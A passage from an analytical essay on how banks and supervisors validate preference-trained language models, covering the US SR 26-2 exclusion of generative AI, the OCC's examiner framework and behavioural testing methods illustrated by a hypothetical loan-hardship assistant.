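| 4. Explainability | Whether each fact in an output has a source | The policy clause behind "two-month deferral" |
| 5. Fairness | Differences between protected groups, or scores on bias benchmarks | The same request under different customers' names |
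| 6. Benchmarking | Results from another model or a simpler method | A fixed menu of hardship options |
| **Outcomes analysis** | | |
| 1. Performance | Quality on several measures, and whether outputs can be reproduced | Support in the bank's policy for every statement |
| 2. Robustness | Effect of small changes to the input | A message that misspells "deferral" |
| 3. Weak spots | Groups of inputs on which the model does badly | Joint loans where one borrower has left |
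| 4. Hallucination | Plausible statements that are false | A fee waiver that doesn't exist |
| 5. Toxicity | Unacceptable language | A reply that scolds the customer |

A bank could begin this work now, and it does much to show that the old headings are still useful. The benchmarking review is especially sensible because Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect the validator to consider whether a simpler method would be enough. A menu listing three options with the interest cost of each might well be safer for a customer who has just lost her job.

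The hallucination checks can miss omissions, though, because they start from what a reply contains. In one, a program estimates how likely a piece of the model's output is to contradict the source document. In another, a language model picks out the main facts in the output, writes questions about them, answers the questions separately and compares the answers. A third generates several outputs from the same prompt and looks for inconsistencies. A reply that describes the deferral correctly but leaves out the interest contradicts nothing in the bank's policy, so it could pass all three.

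The performance review could catch the omission, because it includes completeness. But for an assistant that retrieves documents, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measure completeness against the user's query. If the customer asks only whether she can skip a payment, "yes, for two months" may score as complete. The validator would have to decide in advance that every such answer should include the cost. The five outcomes reviews also leave out outcomes analysis as the Federal Reserve and OCC meant it, since none of them compares a reply with what later happened to the customer.

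None of the eleven reviews covers the preference data behind the underlying model. The closest is the annotation part of the data-quality review, where the validator checks the quality and consistency of ideal summaries or templates, but these are example answers rather than comparisons. The framework mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback only once, as one of several ways a developer can control toxic language. It includes no check on who the raters were, what instructions they had or how strongly the developer weighted their choices.

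Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a reason for not testing the underlying model's data: there are petabytes of it. That is a good reason not to read the pretraining text, but the preference data is far smaller, and a validator can sample it. Reading 400 comparisons at three minutes each would take about 20 hours. From that sample, the validator could estimate how often raters chose the less accurate answer to within about five percentage points, however many comparisons the developer had collected. The obstacle is that the vendor keeps the records.

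Leaving them out makes it harder to design tests. A validator who knew that raters tended to prefer reassuring replies would write test conversations in which reassurance could do harm. Without that knowledge, the validator has to guess which faults to look for. The six conceptual soundness reviews then mostly cover the bank's own work, such as its choice of model, prompts and test samples, with much less on whether the vendor's training was a reason to expect good advice on loans.

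A defender of the existing guidance can reply that this is a gap in one framework. Conceptual soundness already includes data selection, so a bank could add a twelfth review without any new principle. That seems right, but if only new tests are needed, they include some that nobody has yet written down for banks and that a bank could run only with the vendor's help.

### Preference data as expert judgement

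SR 26-2 contains a useful argument for this view, even though it excludes generative AI from its scope. The agencies accept that some models rest on judgement and say that outcomes analysis can test a design that relies on expert judgement. Preference data are recorded human judgements. If a bank may build a model on its experts' judgement and then check the results, it is hard to see why it may not do the same with raters' judgement.

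Suppose a bank has granted too few deferrals to fit a model. It asks three officers who manage troubled loans what share of customers with deferrals will still default within a year. They settle on 30%, which the bank uses. Of the next 200 customers, 84 default, while the estimate implied 60. If customers default independently, the standard deviation is about 6.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The validator asks the officers about their estimate and learns that they were thinking of a year when jobs were easier to find, so the bank changes the figure.

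Preference data are better evidence than this in one respect. The bank can hardly tell from three officers whether one of them is eccentric. OpenAI had about 40 raters, enough to check whether the scores reflected only a few people's quirks. Few banks could run such a check on their own experts.

But the bank can question its officers, and it knows their names, their experience and perhaps their past mistakes. It will probably never speak to a vendor's raters. Nothing suggests that OpenAI tested its contractors on consumer lending, so it is doubtful that they count as experts. This weakens the case for conceptual soundness more than the case for outcomes analysis, because outcomes would have shown the officers' 30% to be wrong even if nobody could have questioned them.

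A more serious difference is that the officers estimated something the bank would later observe, while a rater who prefers the warmer of two replies hasn't predicted anything, so no later event can show that the choice was wrong. Before the bank can begin outcomes analysis, it has to pick an outcome that a good reply should lead to. It might pick the customer applying for a deferral before she misses a payment, but the raters never said that the replies they preferred would lead to that.

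Training also changes the human judgement it uses, whereas the officers' 30% was entered into their model unchanged. In the two-reply example, 73% of raters preferred the warmer reply, but with a low value of β, the model gave that reply to 99% of customers. If customers then did badly, the validator couldn't tell from the outcome alone whether the raters had judged poorly or the developer had exaggerated a reasonable preference.

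Supervisors have long accepted human opinion, in the form of expert judgement, as a foundation for bank models, so it is not an improper foundation in itself. However, the opinions they accepted were about things the bank could later check.

### A model with many purposes

Some critics object that a general-purpose model cannot be validated. A validator asks whether a model's design is justified for its purpose, but the same language model may answer customers, summarise complaints and draft marketing emails. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, describes banks as racing to understand the risks of these "multi-purpose bots". The vendor did not design its model specifically for loan hardship, so there may be no document that justifies the design for that purpose.

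The usual reply is that the bank validates each use, just as it validates the workbook that prices its bonds rather than every calculation the spreadsheet software could do. UK guidance already works this way for vendor models. The PRA accepted that vendors' documents will be less detailed than a bank's own and that vendors needn't reveal proprietary information, but it expects enough detail for banks to "validate their use of the model".

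Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit in software by restricting the model to an approved task, blocking unsuitable questions, and keeping records of conversations to find misuse. For the hardship assistant, a filter could let the model answer questions about deferrals and longer terms and send everything else to an employee.

This works well where the bank controls the input, as with a program that receives only transcripts of complaint calls and summarises them. But a customer can type anything to the hardship assistant, and she may ask in the middle of a permitted conversation whether to empty her retirement account to catch up on the loan. The filter has to recognise that as a different use, and because the filter is probably a model too, someone has to validate it. The reply is weaker still for the open-ended drafting tools that Bhattacharyya and colleagues include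 among banks' applications, because "writing first drafts" covers many uses. For such tools the bank depends mostly on the employee who reads the draft, and that safeguard is missing when the hardship assistant answers a customer directly.

Validating one use at a time can also hide a fault that all the uses share. Suppose a bank runs ten applications on the same underlying model, and the model leaves out an important cost in 1% of its outputs in each. Ten validators, one per application, each read 100 outputs. Each has a 37% chance of finding no omission and another 37% chance of finding exactly one, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Together, the 1,000 outputs they read contain about ten omissions, which looks like a pattern. The PRA made a related point at its roundtables: a technique that seems minor in one portfolio can add up to a larger risk when a bank uses it in many. The bank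 therefore needs to validate each use and compare the findings across uses, because preference training affects them all. Existing guidance allows for this, since it already includes keeping an inventory of models and considering their combined risk.

### How banks are coping

Principles that cover these models help only if banks can apply them. On 9 October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman brought together heads of model risk management from ten UK banks and building societies. SS1/23 had been in force for nearly 17 months, and the participants were still discussing how to reach full compliance. They welcomed its principles and said SS1/23 had raised the standing of model risk within their firms. They also said early AI projects had exposed gaps in how their firms classified, listed, monitored and validated models.

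Some of these problems take money and staff to solve, and firms reported large increases in headcount. Validating text outputs takes a lot of effort, and firms hadn't settled whether the business, the model risk team or a specialist unit should do it. Generative AI also depends on new technology that banks have to approve, and their existing processes weren't designed for it. Many vendors came from outside banking and didn't know what banks need. Oliver Wyman sells advice on such problems and its summary gives no figures, but the complaints are specific enough to be believable.

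The participants also disagreed about what counts as a model. A tool that corrects grammar may fall outside the definition, and some AI systems fall only partly inside it. Classifying a tool as a model brings extra work, so staff have an incentive to avoid doing so. A bank that listed its hardship assistant as a productivity tool might never run any of the eleven reviews. The PRA had noticed something similar in records banks sent it. Some firms' policies required every AI model to be rated at least medium in complexity, but their inventories listed them as low.

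## The view that these models need separate supervision

Bankers disagree about whether a grammar tool is a model, perhaps because nobody wrote the definition with such tools in mind. People who favour separate supervision argue that supervisors wrote model risk guidance for models that produce estimates, and a reply to a customer is not an estimate. They say that stretching the guidance to cover preference-trained models would produce paperwork that looks like validation, and that supervisors would do better to write something new. In April 2026 the US agencies left generative AI out of SR 26-2, but they have not yet told banks what to do instead.

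### Guidance written for estimates

A validator can measure how far an estimate was from the actual outcome. When the car-loan scorecard predicted 200 defaults and the bank had 310, the validator could ask whether chance explained the gap of 110 and how far to adjust the scorecard's constant. If the hardship assistant describes a deferral but leaves out the interest, the validator has no such gap to measure. The validator first has to decide what the reply should have contained, and another validator may decide differently.

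In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC describe models as simplified representations of relationships among "observed characteristics, values, and events". A model that relates debt ratios to defaults fits that description. A language model estimates the probability of the next token, but the bank has no use for that estimate. Preference training also moves those probabilities away from what the pretraining text would predict and towards what raters liked. A validator who compared the probabilities with real text would probably find the preference-trained model less accurate than the pretrained one, but the comparison would not show whether it advises customers well.

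Stretching the guidance can also mislead people who rely on validations. A bank's directors know that staff validate a credit model by comparing its forecasts with actual losses. Suppose the hardship assistant passes the eleven reviews that Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed, none of which includes following up on customers. The bank's inventory then lists it as "validated", like the credit model, and a director could easily assume that someone had checked what happened to the customers.

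The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds a practical objection. It reports that practitioners find traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for these tools, because vendors keep updating them and users apply them to problems the developers never anticipated. It also warns that a bank may be more exposed to criminals if it holds back its AI defences until they pass a process designed for credit-loss models.

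The article overstates the difficulty. Validators never had to understand a model's behaviour completely, and nobody knew in advance how well the scorecard would work on new borrowers. SR 26-2 also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is finished, as long as the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The point about updates is more serious. If validation takes three months and the vendor replaces the model every two months, the bank never finishes validating the version its customers are using.

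In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a roundtable in April that supervisors had gradually expanded the old guidance "beyond its original purpose" and applied it in unintended ways, though she gave no examples. She said technologies such as AI "may require a different approach". The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has made a similar complaint. According to the news site PYMNTS, the institute argued that examiners sometimes apply outdated compliance expectations to AI, which makes banks hesitant to adopt it. Large banks have an interest in fewer questions from examiners, but the complaint is believable because an examiner whose only checklist is for credit models will probably use it on AI too.

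The legal status of the old guidance strengthens this argument. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. If so, examiners who stretched it to cover a new technology were in effect extending a rule without anyone proposing the extension or asking for comments.

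These arguments apply most strongly to outcomes analysis and much less to the guidance on governance, which a separate regime would probably copy. The argument from the definition of a model also applies mainly to the American wording, because the UK's PRA includes qualitative output in its definition.

### Footnote 3 and the request for information

The agencies give a much shorter reason for the exclusion. In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, they write that generative and agentic AI models are out of scope because they "are novel and rapidly evolving." Agentic AI systems carry out tasks as well as write text, for example by filing the customer's deferral request for her. The agencies do not argue that conceptual soundness has no meaning for a language model or that its replies have no outcomes.

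Novelty is a valid reason only for a short time, and ChatGPT was already more than three years old when the agencies wrote the footnote. Rapid change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but the agencies had just cut most of the detail from their guidance.

In the rest of the footnote, the agencies say they expect a bank to work out suitable controls for tools outside SR 26-2 from the way it already manages risk. The bank with the hardship assistant therefore has to choose the assistant's controls itself, and it could decide to run the validation in SR 26-2 anyway.

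In its April bulletin, the OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies appear not to have issued it by early December 2026.

The request won't impose any rules when it comes, because agencies use such requests to gather views before deciding whether to act, as The Daily Record (2026) explains. Some law firms have read more into the promise. Davis Polk told clients that model risk principles for AI "will be set out in future guidance", and Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) also treats formal guidance as forthcoming. They may be right, but the agencies have committed only to asking questions. In *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation*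 (2026), FINOS, a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance, treats the exclusion as a period in which the industry can influence what comes next.

### What the trade associations have asked for

Banks' trade associations have mostly not asked for separate supervision. In an October letter to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) called the existing federal framework, which still included SR 11-7, "well-positioned to accommodate AI". It wanted banks and their examiners to have a clear and consistent understanding of what regulators expect. In a later article, *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the association explains that banks had largely managed AI as an operational risk, using their frameworks for model risk and for outside suppliers.

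In March 2026, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute wrote jointly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that was collecting views on AI agents. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026), they asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance and proposed a "nutrition label", a standard set of facts for a bank's checks on a supplier, with an added layer where the risk or complexity is higher. The hardship bank could use such a label to learn who the vendor's raters were and what instructions they had. Whether the label included those details would depend on who wrote the standard, and vendors could decline to use it if it were voluntary.

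The American Bankers Association also welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation. This is a little awkward to reconcile with the request for technology-neutral guidance, because SR 26-2 leaves out one technology. The two positions are more consistent if read as a preference for flexibility, since both leave banks free to choose their own methods. Either way, the letters are weak support for the idea that preference-trained models need separate supervision.

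### A reward model inside the guidance and a policy outside it

Oddly, the exclusion's wording means that SR 26-2 could cover the reward model used in preference training but not the policy trained against it. This is an interpretation of the text, not an agency ruling.

OpenAI's reward model fits the SR 26-2 definition of a model. It was complex, with 6 billion parameters, it used statistical theory in the form of the Bradley–Terry formula, and its scores were quantitative estimates of what raters would prefer. The agencies state in footnote 3 that the principles apply to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". The reward model seems to be one, since it wrote no text and carried out no tasks.

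| Part of the system | What it produces | Likely position under SR 26-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | A score | In scope, if the bank uses it |
| Policy | Replies | Out of scope, because it is generative |
| LLM judge | Text that contains a grade | Probably out of scope, although the grade is a number |
| Score implied by DPO | A number worked out from two language models' probabilities | Unclear |
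| Interest calculator | A dollar amount | Out of scope, because it follows a fixed rule |

One objection is that the vendor uses the reward model during training and the bank never does, so the agencies could treat it as a tool for making an excluded product. They could also argue that a reward model built from a language model is still generative AI in the ordinary sense. The first objection is probably right for a bank that only licenses the finished assistant.

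The argument doesn't work if the bank runs a reward model itself. Suppose the assistant drafts four replies to each customer, a reward model scores them, and the bank sends the one with the highest score. In the earlier two-reply example, the warmer reply scored higher but left out the interest, and the starting model wrote it 40% of the time. A customer now hears about the interest only if all four drafts mention it, which happens 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. The other 87% get the warmer reply, even though nobody has changed the policy. A bank that chose its replies this way would struggle to deny that it was using a quantitative model.

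If the bank replaces the reward model with an LLM judge that picks the same replies, customers are no better off, but SR 26-2 probably no longer applies. A bank that wanted to avoid a validation could choose an LLM judge for that reason.

A bank could validate the reward model carefully and still miss the main fault. The validator might approve the reward model after finding that its scores predict raters' choices about as well as OpenAI's did. But a low β exaggerates raters' preferences in the training step between the reward model and the policy, so the validator has to examine both models to find the fault.

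### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for its examiners. "Super Intelligence" is now the OCC's term, taken from an executive order, for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The term covers ordinary fraud-detection models as well as chat assistants.

The framework comes closer than anything else in US bank supervision to treating generative models separately. In a footnote, the OCC repeats that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and adds that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic AI. But the OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. In its view, AI adds to or changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk.

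The OCC does not expect banks to act on its supervisory framework for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not assess themselves against the framework and that it contains no enforceable standards. Banks would still be unwise to ignore it, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

One of the framework's sixteen components covers model risk and partly reverses the April exclusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. The scope, frequency and independence of the work may depend on how serious the consequences could be, how fast the system changes, whether it can give different answers to the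 same question, and how far it relies on outside or continuously updated models. The last three clearly apply to the hardship assistant. Within seven months of the exclusion, the OCC was suggesting to its examiners that the old principles might help if suitably adapted, which is close to what supporters of the existing guidance had been proposing.

Several other components bear on the assistant, as Morrison Foerster describe them:

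- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. An assistant that is right 99% of the time could still invent a fee waiver for one customer in a hundred.
- Data governance may address where data came from and whether they are representative. An examiner could use this to ask about preference data.
- Human control comes in two forms. A person may approve each output before anyone uses it, or may watch the system with the power to step in. At the hardship bank, an employee approves each deferral, but the customer reads the assistant's replies before any employee does.

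The OCC also suggests that banks may classify AI by its potential consequences, its authority and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Bowman (2026) made a similar point in July in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the actual use of AI and its importance to the bank should determine the controls, which should be lighter for lower-risk uses.

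This is sensible but hard to reconcile with footnote 3, which bases the guidance's scope on the type of technology a bank uses. If consequences are what matter, an assistant that influences whether a borrower asks for help in time deserves about as much scrutiny as a model that predicts whether she will default. Whether a model generates text should affect how the validator tests it, but not how much the bank cares about the result.

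### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

Critics of the exclusion often accept that the old guidance fitted these models badly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several AI agents work in sequence, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and a mistake can pass along the chain without anyone being responsible for it. If the hardship assistant records the customer's income wrongly and a second agent uses the figure to set her new payment, each agent's owner can blame the other.

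According to the article, insurers and vendors are also unlikely to cover the damage. Since January 2026, insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and vendors cap their contractual liability at 12 months of fees. The bank may have to bear most of a large loss itself, so it has good reason to test the assistant whatever the agencies say.

When the OCC withdrew SR 11-7 in April, it also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. A bank that wanted to adapt detailed official instructions to its assistant would have to work from texts the OCC has withdrawn.

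Defenders of the exclusion reply that banks still have to operate safely and obey the law. The article on regulatory silence calls the footnote "a challenge to adapt faster than the rules can be written" and points out that other regulations on what banks do with AI outputs haven't changed. The agencies also kept their power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. SR 26-2 mentions that power only in relation to poor management of model risk, but the power comes from banking law, so it doesn't depend on whether the guidance counts the assistant as a model.

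This reply is right about the law but much less convincing about the hardship assistant. If 20,000 customers in a year took a deferral without learning that interest keeps running, and each owed $210 more than expected, together they would owe an extra $4.2 million, or about 0.005% of the bank's $80 billion in assets. In her April speech, Bowman said that the Federal Reserve was prioritising matters that lead to a bank's failure, and this would never come close to causing one. Laws against deceiving customers are more relevant, but a case under them would usually begin after customers had complained, whereas validation is supposed to find the omission before any customer uses the assistant.

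Some politicians doubt that examiners can fully use their general powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

Regulators have begun asking about AI in routine examinations anyway, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* says they raised the subject both in writing and in conversation and were not yet prescriptive. Banking Exchange's *US banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI adoption* adds that one of their concerns was whether AI vendors met the security and governance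 standards that apply inside the bank. By October the pressure had grown. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain AI risks.

These systems are still supervised despite the exclusion, but banks have to answer questions without published guidance on what makes a good answer. The Consumer Bankers Association had hoped to avoid roughly this situation. Harker (2026) is less worried, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use now to make sure these systems operate safely.

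State supervisors have gone further in telling banks what to expect. In September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners inspecting a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many far below the $30 billion in assets at which the federal agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most. A small state bank may therefore have a clearer idea of what its examiner will ask about a chat assistant than a large national bank had before November. State attorneys general want Congress to act as well. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes them as pressing for the opposite of what the federal agencies did when they excluded agentic AI from their guidance.

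## The view that banks should test behaviour instead of theory

An examiner may ask the hardship bank how it knows that its assistant works. Supporters of behavioural testing would rather the bank show what the assistant did in tests than describe how the vendor trained the model. They want the validator to judge the whole application, which includes the language model, the bank's instructions, the retrieved documents, the filters and the employees who review the assistant's work. They care much less about why the vendor's training method should produce good answers.

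The reply to the customer who has lost her job may leave out the interest. A test that counts such omissions can find the fault whether it comes from an outdated policy document, an instruction to keep replies short, or raters who preferred reassuring replies.

Tests can also measure the share of customers who get the warmer reply, which the theory of preference training does not determine. In the earlier two-reply example, that share depended on β. A validator who asked the finished assistant the customer's question 200 times could estimate the share to within about seven percentage points without knowing β.

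Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, which is a precedent for judging a model by its behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because a vendor can replace a language model overnight, while an aspirin tablet stays the same from one patient to the next.

Some bankers go further. In a Risk.net comment article, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, the head of AI at a large global bank says "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning the general-purpose model that an application is built on. That bank doesn't try to validate Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but wants banks to validate the applications built on them before use. He accepts that this validation can't be exhaustive, so he adds human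 review and a library of approved prompts. A prompt library suits a tool for employees better than it suits the hardship assistant, because the assistant's customers write their own messages.

### Judging the whole application

In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for testing the whole system. They work for the consultancy Prometeia and draw on its experience validating generative AI at financial institutions, but give no figures from that work.

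Their target is the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. A good score is evidence about a model on its own. A bank's application also splits documents into passages, finds the relevant ones, adds them to the prompt, filters the reply and sometimes passes the customer to an employee. Any of these steps can fail even if the model is excellent. Public benchmarks also don't contain the bank's own products and policies. Payzun and colleagues would use benchmarks to choose between models and then collect evidence under five headings, which for the hardship assistant might include:

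- **Data:** whether the policy documents are current and consistent with one another.
- **Model design:** whether the model, the search method and the prompts suit the task, and whether a smaller model would do.
- **Performance:** how often replies are correct, complete and safe, with the worst failures reported separately from the average.
- **Use and governance:** when the assistant must hand over to an employee, and who approves changes.
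- **IT:** what the customer sees when the vendor's service is down.

Payzun and colleagues consider tests of the final answer necessary but insufficient, because an answer can be right by luck. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a customer that a deferral can last two months, but takes this from an old policy that happens to have the same limit. The answer passes the test. When the bank extends the limit to three months, the assistant keeps saying two. A validator who checked which document the assistant had retrieved would have found the fault earlier.

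They also recommend rerunning tests with one component changed. If the assistant omits the interest in 30 of 100 test conversations, the validator repeats the conversations with the correct policy passage pasted into the prompt, which removes the effect of the search step. If the omissions fall to 4, the search step was probably the cause. If 28 remain, the validator tries different instructions and then a different model. These tests can't show whether a fault in the model came from pretraining or from preference data, but the bank can change vendors without knowing that.

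### Measuring a distribution of answers

According to Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), model validation in banking long rested on an unwritten assumption that the same model, run twice, gives the same answer. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers vary. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, make this variation the thing to measure. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, but write in their own names. Their method has six steps:

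1. Define the task, such as answering "Can I skip a payment?"
2. Choose the language model.
3. Fix the prompt and the settings, including the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens.
4. Run the task many times, each time in a new session with no memory of the others.
5. Collect all the answers.
6. Calculate the share of each answer, usually after grouping answers that mean the same thing.

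The validator then changes something and repeats the process. The change might be a slight rewording, a plausible remark by the user, a personal detail such as age or nationality, or a stressful scenario. One measure of the shift is the total variation distance:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of answer *i* before and after the change, and Σ is the sum over all answers. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

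Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried this by asking Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever, a question with no correct answer. At the lowest temperature they used, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10% of the time. When the user first said "I am spanish", the shares became 80% and 20%. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so one answer in ten would have to change to turn the first distribution into the second. The difference was only five answers in 50 runs, and it disappeared at the next temperature setting, so it may have been chance. For a user who said "I am American", the distance was 0.54, which chance can't plausibly explain.

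A bank could use the same test to see whether older customers hear about deferrals less often than younger ones with the same problem. Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that a shift is not necessarily discrimination. The validator still has to check whether the shift leaves one group worse off.

The distance also ignores how serious a change is. It is 0.02 whether 2% of replies stop mentioning the interest or 2% begin with "Hi" instead of "Hello". The validator therefore has to decide in advance which answers are bad, add up their probabilities and, if possible, estimate how much harm each would do.

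This lets the bank measure how well a control works. Suppose 83% of replies omit the interest, and the share falls to 5% when the bank tells the assistant always to mention it. The instruction has removed 1 − 5/83 = 94% of the omissions. If each omission costs a customer $210, the expected loss per customer falls from about $174 to $10.50. The $210 is probably too high, because some customers would have taken the deferral even if they had known about the interest.

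The album test also gives banks a reason to test the application exactly as they have assembled it. When the user had said in an earlier message that they disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the model still chose it in 4% of answers at the higher temperatures. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino put the same statement in the same message as the question, or in an uploaded file, the album did not appear in a sample of 300 answers. A bank that tested its instruction about interest in one place and then moved it to another would not know how well it worked in the new place.

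### A borrower with a 40% debt ratio

Garcia-Lorite and Merino's other experiment is closer to banking and has a correct answer. They described a borrower with a gross income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments in the past year. The prompt gave rules for classifying the risk as low, medium or high. Medium risk meant a debt-to-income ratio between 30% and 50%, or one missed payment. This borrower's ratio is 40%, so the correct answer is medium.

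They gave the same Gemini model these facts and rules with five differently worded requests. One asked it to calculate the ratio and answer only with the category, and another asked for the category followed by an explanation. They ran each version 100 times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 1,500 answers.

The wording strongly affected how often the model was right. When it was wrong, it rated the borrower high risk, which could lead a bank to refuse the loan or offer worse terms. Asking the model to review the ratio didn't fix this, and for some wordings it made the results worse.

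When the prompt asked for an explanation, the model sometimes began with "High risk", calculated the ratio and then corrected this to medium. A validator who counts the first classification would mark these answers wrong, but every answer to that prompt was right if the final classification counts. Which one should count depends on how the bank uses the reply, because a program that reads only the first line would reject the borrower, while an employee who reads the whole reply would not.

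The experiment shows that a validator can find a fault and a better wording without knowing why the model makes the mistake. But it tested only one borrower and one small model, at temperatures that are probably higher than a bank would choose for lending. A bank also doesn't need a language model to compare 40% with two thresholds. The task is useful as a test because the answer is known, which isn't true of most of the hardship assistant's tasks.

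### Sudjianto's automated tests

Someone has to write the test questions and grade the replies, which is slow. WatersTechnology's *The bank quant who wants to stop genAI hallucinating* describes Agus Sudjianto as a former model risk chief at Wells Fargo who thinks he has found a way to validate language models. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of his method for assistants that answer from a fixed collection of documents, such as the hardship assistant.

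A program first sorts the documents into topics and takes a sample from each, so that rare topics get tested too. A language model writes questions about the sampled documents. Another program turns each sentence in the assistant's reply and its source documents into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

Sudjianto and colleagues measure completeness by checking whether each sentence of the retrieved documents has a close match in the reply. This suits the hardship assistant better than Bhattacharyya and colleagues' method, which compares the reply with the customer's question. If the policy says that interest keeps accruing, a reply that omits this loses points even if the customer never asked about interest.

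A reply that omits an important point may still score well. Suppose the retrieved passage has eight sentences, and the reply matches seven with a similarity of 0.9 but the one about interest with only 0.3. The average is 0.825, not far below the 0.9 for a reply that covers everything. If the validator gives the interest sentence half the total weight, the score drops to 0.6. Sudjianto and colleagues allow such weights, but the validator has to know beforehand which sentence matters.

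To interpret the scores, people grade a sample of replies, and a logistic formula converts each score into the probability that a person would accept the reply. A second sample of graded replies shows how uncertain these probabilities are. The program then marks each new reply as acceptable, unacceptable or too uncertain to classify at a chosen confidence level, and a person can review the uncertain ones. The validator can break the results down by topic and type of question to find weak spots that an average would hide.

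This brings human judgement back into the test. If the reviewers like warm, reassuring replies as much as the vendor's raters did, they will accept the replies that preference training made too common, and the program will learn to accept them too. Reviewers who know consumer lending and have a checklist that includes interest would reduce this risk. Sudjianto and colleagues worried about a similar problem with LLM judges, which may make the same mistakes as the model they grade.

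### What the Financial Stability Institute would accept

Some supervisors' rules could prevent this approach by requiring an explanation that nobody can give. In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviewed model risk guidelines from five countries and found that many of them imply a bank should be able to explain how its models reach their results.

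Read strictly, such a requirement could exclude any large neural network, because nobody can conclusively trace its output to particular combinations of inputs. The United Arab Emirates' standards come close to this, since they require a bank to treat any vendor model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. The hardship bank could hardly license any language model under that rule. Guidelines also tend to put complex models in higher risk tiers, where the requirements apply more intensively, so banks have to provide the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

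Explanation tools don't solve the problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues share the PRA's doubts about them, and add that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. A language model's description of its own reasoning also may not match how it reached the answer.

They suggest that supervisors first ask banks to show how much better a complex model performs than a simpler one. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", subject to how risky its use is. In exchange, the bank might have to provide:

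- frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by outside parties;
- ongoing monitoring of outputs under varying conditions;
- stronger data governance, risk management and human oversight;
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it shows serious flaws, where consumers or the bank's safety could suffer.

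Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would be stricter with models that calculate required capital. A supervisor might allow complex models only for some types of loan, or set a higher minimum for the capital requirement they can produce.

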